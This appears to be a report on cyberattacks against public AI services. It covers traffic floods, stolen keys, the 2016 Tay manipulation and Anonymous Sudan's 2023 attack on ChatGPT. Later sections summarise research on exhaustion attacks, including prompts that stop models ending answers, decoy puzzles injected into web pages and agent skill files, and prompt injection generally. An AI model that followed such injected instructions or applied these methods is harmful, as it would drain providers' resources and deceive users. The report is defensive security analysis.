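# Cyberattacks on public AI services

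## How a public AI service works and where it can be attacked

Cyberattacks on public AI services are attempts to disrupt, defraud, copy or break into the systems through which companies offer AI models to other people. An AI service is a model that the public or paying customers can reach through an app, a website or an API (application programming interface, which lets a customer's own software send requests). Examples include ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, as well as sites that host models built by others. Attackers flood these services with requests, steal their customers' passwords and break into the companies behind them, much as they do with banks and shops. Other attacks are possible because, unlike a bank's website, an AI service spends money computing every answer, provides access that can be resold, and produces answers that a competitor can use to train its own model.

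Security engineers describe the damage in terms of three properties. Availability means that legitimate users can reach the service when they need it. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see information such as private conversations, customers' passwords and the model's weights (the billions of numbers, learned in training, that make up the model). Integrity means that nobody has altered the data or the system's behaviour without permission.

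### The path of one request

A question typed into a chatbot app usually passes through steps like the following, though their order varies and companies seldom publish the full layout of their systems.

The app first looks up the service's address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names, then opens an encrypted connection to the network edge. The edge consists of servers, often run by a specialist company, that filter traffic before it reaches the AI company's own machines. An attacker can keep users from reaching the service by flooding the edge's network links or using up all the connections its servers can hold. Overloading the DNS servers also makes the service unreachable, even though the model is running normally, because apps can't look up its address. An attacker who gained control of the DNS records could send users to a counterfeit site.

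The service next checks who is sending the request. When a person logs in, the app stores a small secret that proves the login on later requests. A customer's software instead sends an API key, a secret string that the service uses to identify and bill the customer. Both secrets are worth stealing because anyone who holds them can use them. Attackers can also flood the login page with traffic. If it fails, users can't log in, though those already logged in may notice nothing.

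A rate limiter then rejects the request if the customer's recent usage is too high. If the request passes, a safety filter checks it for forbidden content, and often checks the answer too. The filter may itself be a small model, in which case even a blocked request uses some computing power. Users try to word requests so that the filter misses them.

The scheduler decides which processors will handle the request and when, and usually groups it with other people's requests to keep the hardware busy. Some customers pay for priority. For example, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has sold a "Priority Tier" with capacity reserved for its buyers. The model reads the whole input, then writes its answer one token at a time. A token is about three quarters of an English word. While the model works, the processor's memory holds intermediate results for the entire conversation, so a long conversation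 uses memory as well as processing time, and an attacker can exhaust either one.

The model may also read web pages, emails or files that other people wrote. This allows prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the material and the model follows them as if its user had given them. A rival who collects enough of the model's answers can also use them to train another model, which is called distillation.

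After sending the answer to the user, the service logs the request, adds the tokens to the customer's bill and stores the conversation. An attacker who reaches the storage may get millions of conversations, compared with one from intercepting a single request. An intruder who can alter the logs may remove evidence of the intrusion. An attacker with someone else's key can also run up charges that the key's owner will have to pay or dispute.

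### What a rate limiter counts

Rate limiting is the main control against overuse of every kind. Anthropic describes its limits in unusual detail in *Rate limits*, a page of its API documentation. The company caps the number of requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute for each customer organisation as a whole. On the lowest standard tier, the limits for the model Claude Fable 5.2 are 4,000 requests, 500,000 input tokens and 100,000 output tokens a minute.

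Counting requests would not be enough, because the cost of serving a customer depends on the number of tokens. Under these limits, a customer who sends all 4,000 requests can receive an average of only 25 output tokens for each, about one sentence. A customer whose answers run to 1,000 tokens will reach the limit of 100,000 output tokens after 100 requests, a fortieth of the request allowance. The token limits therefore usually take effect before the request limit does.

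Anthropic enforces the limits with a standard method called a token bucket (the "tokens" here are units of allowance, not of text). The allowance refills continuously up to a maximum, and each request uses some of it. A limit of 60 requests a minute might be enforced as one a second, in which case a sudden burst would fail even if the minute's total were within the limit. A separate "ramp limit" allows an organisation to go only one step above its highest recent usage in any minute, which slows down a thief who has just stolen the key to a little-used account.

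Anthropic also caps a customer's monthly bill at $500, $1,000 or $200,000, depending on tier, and customers can set a lower limit. The cap limits how much a stolen key can cost its owner, but losses can still reach $200,000 a month on the highest of these tiers, and customers with individually arranged terms have no monthly cap.

All these limits apply to one customer at a time, so ten thousand accounts that each stay within their allowance can together overwhelm a service. Anthropic therefore starts new organisations on lower limits and raises them as they build up a history of use, which it describes as part of its defence against fraud. Chen (2026), in a guide for developers, explains that Anthropic's API returns code 429 when a customer has exceeded a limit and code 529 when the company's own capacity is saturated. Code 529 does not prove an attack, because ordinary popularity also causes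 it.

### Five aims

Most attacks on AI services have one of five aims.

| Aim | What the attacker gets | Property damaged | Where it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping the service | Disruption, or leverage for extortion | Availability | Edge, DNS, login page, processors |
| Using it without paying | Model access to use or resell | Confidentiality of keys and passwords | Login, API keys, billing |
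| Copying the model | Training material for a rival | Confidentiality of what the company built | The answers |
| Turning it against its users | Private data, or actions taken in the user's name | Integrity, then confidentiality | Material the model reads |
| Breaking into the company | Conversations, source code, perhaps weights | Any of the three | Storage, staff accounts, suppliers |

These aims require different kinds of access. An attacker who hides instructions on a web page needs no account with the AI service, only for a user's assistant to read the page. One who breaks in through a supplier may never send the model a request. Stopping the service, running up its costs and copying its model all become possible when an application lets users run the model without adequate limits, according to *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks from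 the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP). The entry uses the term "denial of wallet" for attacks that leave a service running but make it ruinously expensive. Its recommended defences include limits on input size, timeouts for demanding tasks, and a design that drops some functions under load so that the rest keep working. To hinder copying, it also advises companies to withhold the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next token, because these reveal more about the model than the text alone.

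Whether copying a model counts as an "attack" is debatable. The copier may pay for every token and exploit no fault in the software, but still breaks a contract. Anthropic's terms for schools, for instance, prohibit unapproved resale of its services and their use to train competing models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* uses the word in its title and argues that a copied model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, though the company has an obvious commercial interest in that label. This report covers copying because it targets the service and its owner, and because copiers working at scale usually disguise their accounts.

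An attack on a service also differs from misuse of it in its target. A criminal who asks a chatbot to write malicious code for use against a hospital is misusing the chatbot, and the hospital is the victim. In September 2026 WDBO, a Florida radio station, carried a news report on Anthropic's third account of such cases since March 2025, which included malicious code and the prompts behind it. Such cases are outside the scope of this report. An episode can involve both attack and misuse: if someone steals an API key and then writes malware with it, the theft is an attack on the service and its customer, and the malware is misuse.

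### How floods work

A denial-of-service attack (DoS) makes a service unavailable by using up something it needs. In a distributed attack (DDoS), the traffic comes from many machines, so blocking any single address does little to stop it. In the cruder kind, the attacker tries to send more data than the victim's network links or equipment can carry.

One way to produce that much data is a reflection attack. *UDP-Based Amplification Attacks*, an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes how these attacks exploit internet services that use UDP, a protocol that sends data without first setting up a connection and does not verify the sender's address. An attacker can send a small request to a third party's server with the victim's address as the sender's, so the server replies to the victim, who sees the traffic arriving from an innocent machine. If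 the reply is larger than the request, the attacker has also multiplied the traffic.

The amplification factor is the size of the reply divided by the size of the request. For DNS servers it ranges from 28 to 54. AWS's *UDP reflection attacks*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, gives the example of a 64-byte request that produces over 3,400 bytes of unwanted traffic (64 × 54 = 3,456). Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for more than a fifth of the web, says a flood of 100 gigabits per second (Gbps) can knock most unprotected data centres offline (Cloudflare, 2026). To produce that flood, an attacker needs to send about 1.9 Gbps of forged requests at a factor of 54 (100 ÷ 54), or about 3.6 Gbps at a factor of 28. The true requirement is somewhat higher, because the factor leaves out the addressing information that accompanies each packet.

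Some protocols can amplify traffic far more than DNS. CISA lists a factor of 557 for a protocol that synchronises clocks, and between 10,000 and 51,000 for memcached, a program that websites use to keep data in fast memory. Network operators could stop much of this traffic by discarding packets whose sender address is plainly false, as CISA advises, but the networks that would have to do the filtering are seldom the ones that are flooded.

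Attackers can also send traffic directly from a botnet, a network of hacked devices, often home routers and cameras, under one operator's control. Cloudflare (2025) estimated that one botnet, Aisuru, had between one and four million infected devices, and The Hacker News (2025) reported that it had produced a flood of 29,700 gigabits per second for 69 seconds. If every device had taken part, each would have sent between 7 and 30 megabits per second, which many home connections can manage.

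Few attackers build a botnet themselves. Aisuru was for hire, and cheaper "booter" services let customers use a website to choose a target and pay for a few minutes of flooding. Their attacks are typically small and brief. Of the 18.2 million network-level attacks that Cloudflare (2026) counted on its own network in the third quarter of 2026, 96% ended within ten minutes and 98% stayed below 1 Gbps. Such attacks can still be enough, since according to Cloudflare 0.1 Gbps will overwhelm a server or website, and the disruption may continue for hours after the flood ends. Cloudflare sells protection against floods and has a reason to stress the danger, but nobody disputes that an unprotected server is easy to overwhelm.

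Police have pursued both the sellers and the buyers of DDoS attacks. Operation PowerOFF, a joint action by 21 countries, targeted more than 75,000 users of DDoS-for-hire services and took down 53 domains. The effect of police action is hard to judge. Attacks above 1,000 Gbps fell from 805 in the second quarter of 2026 to 251 in the third, and Cloudflare suggests that the dismantling of Aisuru and three other botnets may be the reason. But the authorities acted against the botnets early in the year, and the number of attacks rose more than sixfold in the spring before it fell.

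An application-layer attack consists of complete, normal-looking web requests, each of which makes the server do some work. A server accepts such a request only after a two-way exchange with the sender, so a forged address is useless and the attacker needs real machines, either a botnet or a set of proxies (intermediaries that relay requests and hide their origin). This traffic is much harder to filter than DNS replies that nobody requested, because a chatbot question sent from a home internet connection looks like any other customer's question.

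### Why an AI service is easier to exhaust

A chatbot has to compute each answer afresh, whereas a news site can prepare a page once and serve copies to a million readers from servers near them. An AI service can save some computation by caching the processed form of text that a customer sends repeatedly, but it still has to generate the output. In Anthropic's example, a customer limited to 2 million input tokens a minute can process 10 million if 80% of them come from the cache.

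An attacker can therefore do more harm than the amount of traffic would usually suggest. A question of a hundred characters might call for an answer of 2,000 tokens. That is roughly 10 kilobytes of text, less than a small photograph, but the model has to generate the tokens one at a time. Many models also use computing power to generate hidden reasoning, which is working text that comes before the answer and that the user may never see. The attacker thus gets a kind of amplification in computing work without forging an address or sending much data, and a defence that checks only for large volumes of traffic will miss it.

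AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, widen the gap. Eilon Cohen of the security company Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one user request can set off dozens or hundreds of operations, including repeated calls to the model and retries of failed steps. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* (2026) reports that unbounded consumption rose from tenth in OWASP's 2025 list to sixth in the 2026 edition. Invicti, another security company, says the new entry covers unequal costs and the drain on resources from reasoning models.

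A website under load can usually rent additional ordinary servers within minutes, but the specialised processors that run large models are harder to get. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Capacity was also growing quickly, and Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, put the increase for agents' work at 4.6-fold. Constantin (2026), in *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta*, reported that Google had restricted Meta's use of its models because demand exceeded capacity. The shortage is uneven, and The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* describes start-ups trying to get rid of processors they had over-ordered. But one company's spare processors are little help to another during an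 attack unless the second company has already arranged to use them. A relatively small attack can therefore overwhelm a service that normally runs close to capacity.

Free accounts make it easier to flood a chatbot with requests. Chatbot companies compete for users and let people sign up with little more than an email address or phone number, so an attacker can spread requests over many accounts. Companies can respond by limiting what free accounts may do, but this also restricts ordinary users. In November 2026, DeepSeek's users found that the company had introduced daily quotas and shortened the longest permitted input to about 40,000 characters, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026). Some users reported reaching their daily limit in under two hours. DeepSeek set the limits because it lacked computing power, with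 no suggestion of an attack, but the same limits would also have made an attack less effective.

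## The first attacks on public chatbots, 2016 to 2023

### Tay, March 2016

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft's research arm and its Bing search team released Tay, an experimental chatbot, on Twitter. Tay imitated a young American woman, and Microsoft told users that the bot would get smarter the more they chatted with it. Within hours it was posting racist and other abusive messages. Microsoft suspended the account about a day after the launch. By then Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. It had averaged more than 60 tweets a minute, far too many for staff to check by hand.

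A Microsoft spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's "commenting skills", in a statement that appeared in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. That Friday, Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, apologised in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016). He attributed the episode to "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability, and accepted full responsibility for failing to foresee it.

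Lee did not say what the vulnerability was. PCWorld reported that many observers believed it was Tay's "repeat after me" function, which let a user supply a phrase for Tay to post under its own name. They also believed that Tay added these phrases to its vocabulary, which would have been more serious because the bot could then use them in conversations with other people. eWeek described Tay as first parroting offensive remarks and later producing its own, which is consistent with Tay learning from users but does not prove it.

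The coordination is also poorly documented. Lee didn't say how many accounts were involved or where the users had organised, so the claim that they coordinated depends on Microsoft's own judgement. The company had a reason to call the incident an attack rather than a design mistake, though it was probably both. According to Neowin, Lee said that Microsoft had built filters, run user studies and stress-tested the bot before its release. The company already had another chatbot with 40 million users. But Lee described the stress tests as a way to make talking to Tay a positive experience, which the attackers wanted to spoil. They didn't need a stolen password or a flaw in Twitter's software, because they could do it by sending Tay messages like any other user.

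### ChatGPT's outages of November 2023

The attack on ChatGPT in November 2023 was a more familiar kind, a flood of traffic. OpenAI still took a day to say publicly that it might be under attack. Heavy use of a chatbot can look like this kind of attack. According to The Stack, OpenAI's engineers mistook real customers for a DDoS attack when ChatGPT launched in 2022.

On Monday 6 November OpenAI held DevDay, its first in-person event for developers, where it presented a new model and a tool for building custom versions of ChatGPT. ChatGPT then had about 100 million weekly users. The outages began the following evening. The table gives Pacific time and draws on OpenAI's status notices, two of which survive as copies in a thread on the company's developer forum, *Partial outage across ChatGPT and the API* (2023), and in IsDown's *Outage in OpenAI* (2023).

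| Incident | Start and end | Length | Cause given in the notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial outage | 7 Nov 19:52 to 20:47 | 55 minutes | None |
| Full outage | 8 Nov 05:42 to 07:16 | 94 minutes | A problem "identified" but not described |
| Periodic outages | 8 Nov 12:03 to 9 Nov 13:21 | 25 hours 18 minutes | From 19:49 on 8 Nov, traffic resembling a DDoS attack |

The last figure is how long OpenAI kept the incident open. ChatGPT worked for part of that time. OpenAI reported a fix after 38 minutes, but the problem returned.

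The first explanation for the outages was heavy use. On the Wednesday, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that use of the new DevDay features was far above expectations and warned of instability "due to load", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT and APIs affected by ‘periodic outages’ after DDoS attack* (2023). That evening, 23 hours and 57 minutes after the first notice, OpenAI's *Periodic outages across ChatGPT and API* (2023) attributed the outages to "an abnormal traffic pattern reflective of a DDoS attack". It gave no traffic volume and named no suspect, and OpenAI did not immediately answer BNN Bloomberg's request for more information.

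Both explanations may be right, since the launch may have left OpenAI little spare capacity to absorb a flood of traffic. The notices do not show how much each contributed, and they do not link the full outage on Wednesday morning to an attack. ChatGPT and the API went down again for 47 minutes on 12 November, and OpenAI (2023) reported only that it had found the root cause.

Developers' complaints suggest that someone was treating the traffic as hostile well before the public notice. In *Partial outage across ChatGPT and the API*, customers whose software ran on shared cloud platforms described hours of refused requests after OpenAI had reported its services back to normal on Tuesday. The refusals carried code 429, which usually means the sender has exceeded a limit, but these customers were well below theirs, and the same requests worked from other places. One customer concluded that the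 refusals depended on the sender's IP address.

Two of the customers posted their full error messages, which came from Cloudflare, the company filtering OpenAI's traffic. The messages gave wait times of 79,476 and 74,667 seconds before another attempt, or about 22 and 21 hours. If these were the times left on 24-hour blocks, the blocks began at about 19:34 and 19:59 on Tuesday, one before and one after OpenAI's first notice. An automatic defence that blocked suspicious addresses would produce this pattern, and would also block innocent customers who shared an address with someone sending too many requests. But a surge of genuine requests from a shared address might have triggered the same defence, so the timing doesn't prove an attack.

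Other chatbots had trouble too. CNBC, as cited by PYMNTS, reported that some users of Claude 2 received a message about "unexpected capacity constraints" on Wednesday morning. Google's Bard had an outage at around the same time, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Resolves Periodic ChatGPT And API Outages Caused By DDoS Attacks* (2023). People locked out of ChatGPT may have overloaded its competitors by switching to them, but the cause of Claude's trouble remains unknown.

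### Anonymous Sudan and its tool

A group called Anonymous Sudan used Telegram, a messaging service where its channels had as many as 80,000 subscribers, to claim responsibility for the attack. The BBC journalist Joe Tidy, quoted by Search Engine Journal (2023), noticed that the group started posting as the servers went down, before OpenAI had mentioned an attack. The group said it attacked OpenAI because the company was American, cooperated with Israel and was biased against Palestinians, according to SecurityWeek's *Major ChatGPT Outage Caused by DDoS Attack*. It also threatened persistent attacks unless OpenAI dismissed its head of research and changed the chatbot's behaviour, according to *Affidavit*, a sworn statement from March 2024 by Peterson, the FBI agent who led the investigation.

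The group told its followers that it had used a tool called SkyNet, also known as Godzilla Botnet and InfraShutdown. Despite the word "botnet", the tool did not depend on hacked devices. Amazon employees who examined attacks on the company's cloud customers told Peterson that the traffic came from open proxies, machines whose settings let them forward other people's traffic automatically. The group's own server sent commands to many of these machines, which passed the requests on to the victim.

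This arrangement suited application-layer attacks, which need real machines to send the requests. Blocking the proxies one by one is slow, and blocking whole ranges of addresses shuts out customers. The group also looked for proxies in particular countries. In October 2023, during a campaign against Israeli sites, one member emailed to ask for as many different Israeli addresses as possible, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024). Local addresses would have helped the group reach any site that had blocked foreign visitors.

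Nobody has published a description of the traffic that hit OpenAI, so the claim that the attack targeted the application layer is inferred from what the group sold and said. Its adverts in February and June 2023 promoted the tool as "Layer 7", the engineers' name for the application layer. In April its leader asked another Telegram user to help take Google down at layer 4, where cruder floods operate, because he could not do it himself. On 12 November, four days after the ChatGPT outage, the group advertised a way around Cloudflare's protection for $5,000 and boasted that 10,000 requests a second would be enough to bring down a website. If each request took up a kilobyte, that would be only 0.08 gigabits per second, which is tiny by the standards of network floods. A seller's boast is poor evidence of performance, but the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that the group had attacked Cloudflare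 itself on 9 November.

Outsiders could also rent the tool. An advert on 11 November 2023 offered access for $100 a day, $600 a week or $1,700 a month. Peterson found more than 100 users, including administrators and customers, and records of over 35,000 attacks in about a year. Prosecutors later put the damage at more than $10 million, according to CircleID's *Sudanese Nationals Charged in Global Cyberattack Campaign*.

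### The Russian theory and the US charges

In 2023 many security specialists thought that the name Anonymous Sudan was a disguise. SecurityWeek reported that the group appeared to have no ties to Sudan and seemed to be linked to Russian hackers, including a group called KillNet, and that some in the industry suspected the Russian government. *Cyberattack Strikes OpenAI*, an article on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, described the attack on ChatGPT as "apparently tied to the Kremlin". There were reasons for suspicion: Anonymous Sudan had publicly claimed an affiliation with KillNet, it posted in Russian as well as English, and its targets, which ranged from Dutch airports to a fan-fiction archive, were hard to explain as the choices of Sudanese activists.

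The theory now looks weak. In October 2024 US prosecutors unsealed charges against two Sudanese brothers, Ahmed Salah Yousif Omer, then 22, and Alaa Salah Yusuuf Omer, 27. Prosecutors allege that Ahmed directed the attacks and that Alaa wrote code for the servers used in them. Both are charged with conspiracy to damage computers, and Ahmed faces three further charges over attacks on Microsoft, the games company Riot Games and Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital that had to redirect emergency patients. Ahmed could receive a life sentence, according to Axios' *Feds unmask duo running one of the most prolific hacker gangs* (2024).

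The charges name OpenAI only in the conspiracy count, where the U.S. Department of Justice lists 145 "overt acts", steps the conspirators allegedly took to carry out their plan. Four of them concern ChatGPT. According to the first, Ahmed Omer or an accomplice used the group's server to attack OpenAI's servers from 7 to 8 November 2023 and caused "significant disruption". The other three are Telegram posts about the attack. Since one proven overt act is enough, a jury could convict both brothers of conspiracy without deciding who attacked ChatGPT. Another entry alleges an attack in January 2024 on the API address of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, but does not mention any effect. No entry mentions Anthropic.

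The evidence about who ran the group is strong. PayPal, another victim, investigated the attacks on its platform and identified customer accounts that it believed the group used. The email records behind those accounts led the FBI to Ahmed Omer. Peterson, the FBI agent, also used a cooperating witness to buy access to the tool for $600 from a seller called WilfordCEO, and tested it. He later found those test attacks in the group's database, which showed that its records were accurate. Many attacks launched from the administrator's account matched ones that the group had claimed on Telegram.

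In March 2024 Peterson interviewed both brothers. During the interview with Ahmed's brother, the group announced on its Telegram channel that an attack on the United Arab Emirates had started. The brother contacted Ahmed and then said he had stopped it, and the post disappeared. According to Peterson, Ahmed then admitted to being WilfordCEO and to helping run both the tool and the group.

Peterson rejected the theory that Russia was behind the group, saying that people based in Sudan led it, though it might share KillNet's ideology and sometimes seemed to act together with KillNet. The indictment alleges no state sponsor, and it describes two exchanges that would be odd for a Russian operation. In January 2023 Ahmed Omer asked a Telegram user whether he was responsible for a channel called Anonymous Russia, then asked him to share a post. Three months later Omer asked an accomplice to be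 ready to attack Sudanese government websites if the country's internet went down. CrowdStrike, a security company that supported the investigation, said the charges were strong evidence that the group was not a government front, and Martin Estrada, then the US attorney in Los Angeles, said the group had a "Sudanese nationalist ideology," as CBS News reported.

None of this rules out that someone else privately encouraged or paid the group. Prosecutors refer to three unnamed accomplices and say that the grand jury knows who two of them are, but do not say this of the third, the group's spokesperson. But no published evidence shows that a government ordered the attack on ChatGPT, and repeating the Russian attribution as fact was already a mistake in 2023.

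The FBI seized and disabled the tool in March 2024, according to the prosecutors' announcement reproduced in Flashpoint's *Two Sudanese Nationals Indicted for Alleged Role in Anonymous Sudan Cyberattacks* (2024). Krebs on Security (2024) reported that the brothers had been in custody since their arrest that month. The Justice Department would not tell reporters where they were, and it did not confirm the arrests to The Record (*Sudanese brothers charged for 'Anonymous Sudan' attacks targeting critical infrastructure*). Peterson's *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint*, sworn in May 2026 in a case about a different botnet, lists Anonymous Sudan among past investigations without giving an outcome, although it mentions the convictions in an earlier botnet case. There appears to have been no public report of a plea, trial or sentence by early December 2026, so the account of the ChatGPT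 attack remains an allegation.

### What the claim proved

Anonymous Sudan usually backed its claims with reports from Check Host, a website that tests whether another site is responding. Such a report shows that a site was down at a certain moment, but not why, and anyone who notices an outage can produce one. On 5 March 2024, for example, the group posted a screenshot of Facebook being down among its boasts about real attacks. Peterson later heard from a third party that internal problems at Facebook had caused the outage.

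Anonymous Sudan also tried to get others to repeat its claims. After an internet provider in Chad lost its connection in January 2024, an accomplice emailed NetBlocks, an organisation that monitors internet access, and asked it to report the disruption. A second email named Anonymous Sudan as the cause and ended "I'm a journalist", according to the U.S. Department of Justice. If NetBlocks had passed this on, readers might have mistaken the group's own claim for independent confirmation.

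In November 2023, the public evidence that the group had attacked ChatGPT consisted of a claim it made while the service was failing, its record of earlier attacks, and OpenAI's statement that the traffic resembled a DDoS attack. This evidence made the claim believable, but the group could still have been taking credit for someone else's attack or for an overload that began with DevDay. The FBI later obtained stronger evidence from the records on the server that launched the group's attacks. But the published documents do not reproduce the entries for OpenAI or match them to particular outages. For the group's attacks on CNN and *The Washington Post*, by contrast, prosecutors cite private messages in which Ahmed Omer shared screenshots of the server's logs.

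Server records also can't establish why the group did it. Its anger over Gaza may have been sincere, but publicity helped its sales, and members put their sales contacts at the end of posts about successful attacks. Three days after ChatGPT went down, they were advertising a limited-time price. The group had mixed politics with money before. On 5 June 2023 it told Microsoft that its attacks were a response to possible American intervention in Sudan, and the same day it offered to stop them for a million dollars.

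## Requests designed to exhaust a model, 2020 to 2026

Anonymous Sudan boasted that 10,000 requests a second would bring down a website. An attacker who can make each request take much more computation needs far fewer. The attacker doesn't have to send them any faster than an ordinary customer would, so only the amount of computation distinguishes them from normal requests.

### Sponge examples

Researchers demonstrated such requests in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, with inputs they called sponge examples because they soak up time and energy. Two inputs of the same length can require very different amounts of computation from a language model. Software divides a text into tokens before the model processes it, and a common word usually becomes one token, while a rare or misspelt one becomes several. Some inputs also lead to much longer outputs than others. To find sponge examples, the researchers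 sent a batch of inputs, kept those that took longest, combined and altered them, and repeated the process.

Inputs designed to exhaust language models raised energy use and delay about 30-fold when researchers could inspect the models' internals, according to the summary in *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), which applies the same idea to a different type of network. A 50-character input to Microsoft's commercial translation service raised the response time from about a millisecond to several seconds. Image-recognition models used only 1% to 3% more energy because they convert every picture to the same size and do nearly the same calculations on each.

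As a simple defence, the researchers proposed measuring how much computation ordinary inputs use and cutting off any request that uses far more. This works when ordinary requests resemble one another, but it is harder to apply to a chatbot, where one customer wants a yes or no and the next wants a long computer program.

### Prompts that keep a model from stopping

A language model ends its answer by producing an end marker. At every step it assigns a probability to each possible next token, including this marker. If a prompt keeps the marker's probability low, the model will continue writing until it reaches a limit set by the operator.

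Early methods such as Engorgio used a model's weights to calculate which changes to a prompt would suppress the marker that ends a response. The attacker therefore needs access to a model's weights, though the resulting prompts sometimes work on other models. *ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that these methods also tend to produce gibberish prompts, which a filter can catch by measuring how improbable the text is.

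Manu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service*, compared attacks that need no access to a model's weights. The attacker can send the model text and see its answers, and knows how it divides text into tokens. The researchers built two automated attacks. One evolves prompts of three to seven English-looking tokens, much as the sponge researchers evolved theirs, by favoring those that produce long answers. The other uses a small neural network that learns, also from answer length, to write an opening of up to 64 tokens.

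The breeding method worked clearly on only one of three models. On Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, the answers averaged 1.39 times the model's context window (the amount of text it is designed to handle at once), compared with 0.51 times when the prompts were short strings of random words. The figures were 0.47 and 0.42 on LLaMA-2-7B, and 0.49 and 0.50 on DeepSeek-Coder-7B. The DeepSeek-Coder results do not support Manu and colleagues' conclusion that their method beat all the simpler prompts on every model.

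The trained attacker did much better. Over 1,000 runs with a limit of 16,384 tokens, it raised Phi-3-mini's average answer from 2,687 tokens to 11,061, and 46% of answers reached the limit. On LLaMA-2-7B, the model it had trained against, the average rose from 1,477 to 8,342. The average for the larger LLaMA-2-13B-Chat rose from 369 to 2,055, and none of its answers reached the limit.

All these models are small, old and open to download. The experiments did not cover models with 30 billion or more parameters, or the filters and rate limits of a commercial service. The prompts were optimised for length alone, so they may look odd enough for a provider to block.

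### Decoy problems and hidden reasoning

Reasoning models gave attackers another way to increase the computation a request uses. Such a model may write thousands of tokens of hidden reasoning before a two-sentence answer, and the number depends on how hard the task seems. An attacker can therefore make the model generate more tokens without lengthening the visible answer.

*OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses decoy problems to exhaust a model. The attacker places a puzzle in a web page or file that an application will read while answering another person's question. Text around the puzzle prompts the model to solve it in its hidden reasoning before answering the user. This is a form of prompt injection, but the user has little reason to suspect it because the answer is usually as accurate as it would be without the puzzle. The attacker needs no account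 with the application and can prepare the puzzle on a different model.

A Sudoku worked better as a decoy than harder problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Three models used an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens on the Sudoku and 8,923 on the Olympiad problems. Kumar and colleagues suggest that models spend longest on tasks with many small steps that they can check, because they try again after each failed check. Most of their tests used a planning problem with this property.

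The tests covered nine models, including OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7. The largest increase in reasoning tokens was 46-fold, when o1 went from about 160 tokens to 7,440 on a set of reading-comprehension questions. The multiple was that high largely because those questions normally require little reasoning. On questions that normally took 570 tokens, o1 used 7,150, a 13-fold increase. The decoy added roughly 7,000 tokens in both cases, which is a better guide to the cost than the multiple.

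Newer models were no more resistant. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, used 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7. Coding agents were vulnerable too. When Kumar and colleagues planted decoys in a "skill" file, which tells an agent how to do a type of task, reasoning rose 2.8-fold in Claude Code, 4.3-fold in OpenAI's Codex and 12.7-fold in OpenCode, an open-source agent. The finished programs still passed all their tests.

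Three commercial and open-source detectors of malicious prompts missed the decoys, which contain nothing forbidden. Having another model rewrite the retrieved text worked better. This cut reasoning to 0.5–1.5 times the normal amount, but accuracy fell from 60% to 40–50%. *CODE* (2026) applies a similar attack to systems that answer questions from a collection of documents, by planting material in the collection that makes the model reason for longer.

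An attacker with an account can also send such prompts directly. Liu and colleagues trained a model to write short, natural-sounding questions that provoke long reasoning. Across ten models, including commercial ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the answers and reasoning together averaged 18,759 tokens, six to seven times as many as ordinary questions produced. The method does not seem to suit every setting, since reasoning increased only 1.12-fold when Kumar and colleagues used it as a comparison in tests on o1.

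### How thirty answers can fill a service

Suppose a service has 100 slots, each writing one answer at a time at 50 tokens a second. An ordinary answer of 500 tokens takes 10 seconds. If seven questions arrive every second, 7 × 10 = 70 slots are busy on average and 30 are free.

An attacker now sends one request every 20 seconds, and each produces an answer of 30,000 tokens. At 50 tokens per second, each answer takes 30,000 ÷ 50 = 600 seconds to write. By the time the first answer is about to finish, the attacker holds 600 ÷ 20 = 30 slots and the service is full. Every 20 seconds, the service receives 140 ordinary requests and one malicious request. The attack makes up 0.7% of the requests and 30% of the tokens written.

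The attack does little damage until the service is full, after which any extra demand creates a queue. If the attacker sends requests half as often, those requests occupy 15 slots and hardly anyone has to wait. A rise from seven to eight ordinary questions a second would normally leave 20 slots free, but during the attack it lengthens the wait by more than five seconds every minute until the surge ends.

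Three such requests a minute produce 90,000 output tokens, within the 100,000 a minute that Anthropic allows a customer on its lowest standard tier. But large providers have far more than 100 slots. To fill the same share of a service with 100,000 slots, the attacker would need 90 million tokens a minute and at least 900 accounts with that allowance. At the price of $50 per million output tokens that Kumar and colleagues give for Fable 5, the attacker would owe the victim $4,500 a minute. The attack makes more sense against a small service, or with accounts that aren't billed by the token.

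### ThinkTrap's slow attack

In *ThinkTrap* (2025), Li, Wang and colleagues tried to use up a service's capacity while staying within a limit of ten requests a minute. Their attacker is an ordinary API customer with a small budget who can see the model's answers but not its internals.

Finding a suitable prompt is difficult because tokens can be combined in so many ways. Li and colleagues reduced the search to 20 adjustable numbers. A fixed formula turns the numbers into a 20-token prompt, using the vocabulary of a publicly available model. Their program sends the prompt, measures the answer's length, and adjusts the numbers towards those that gave the longest answers.

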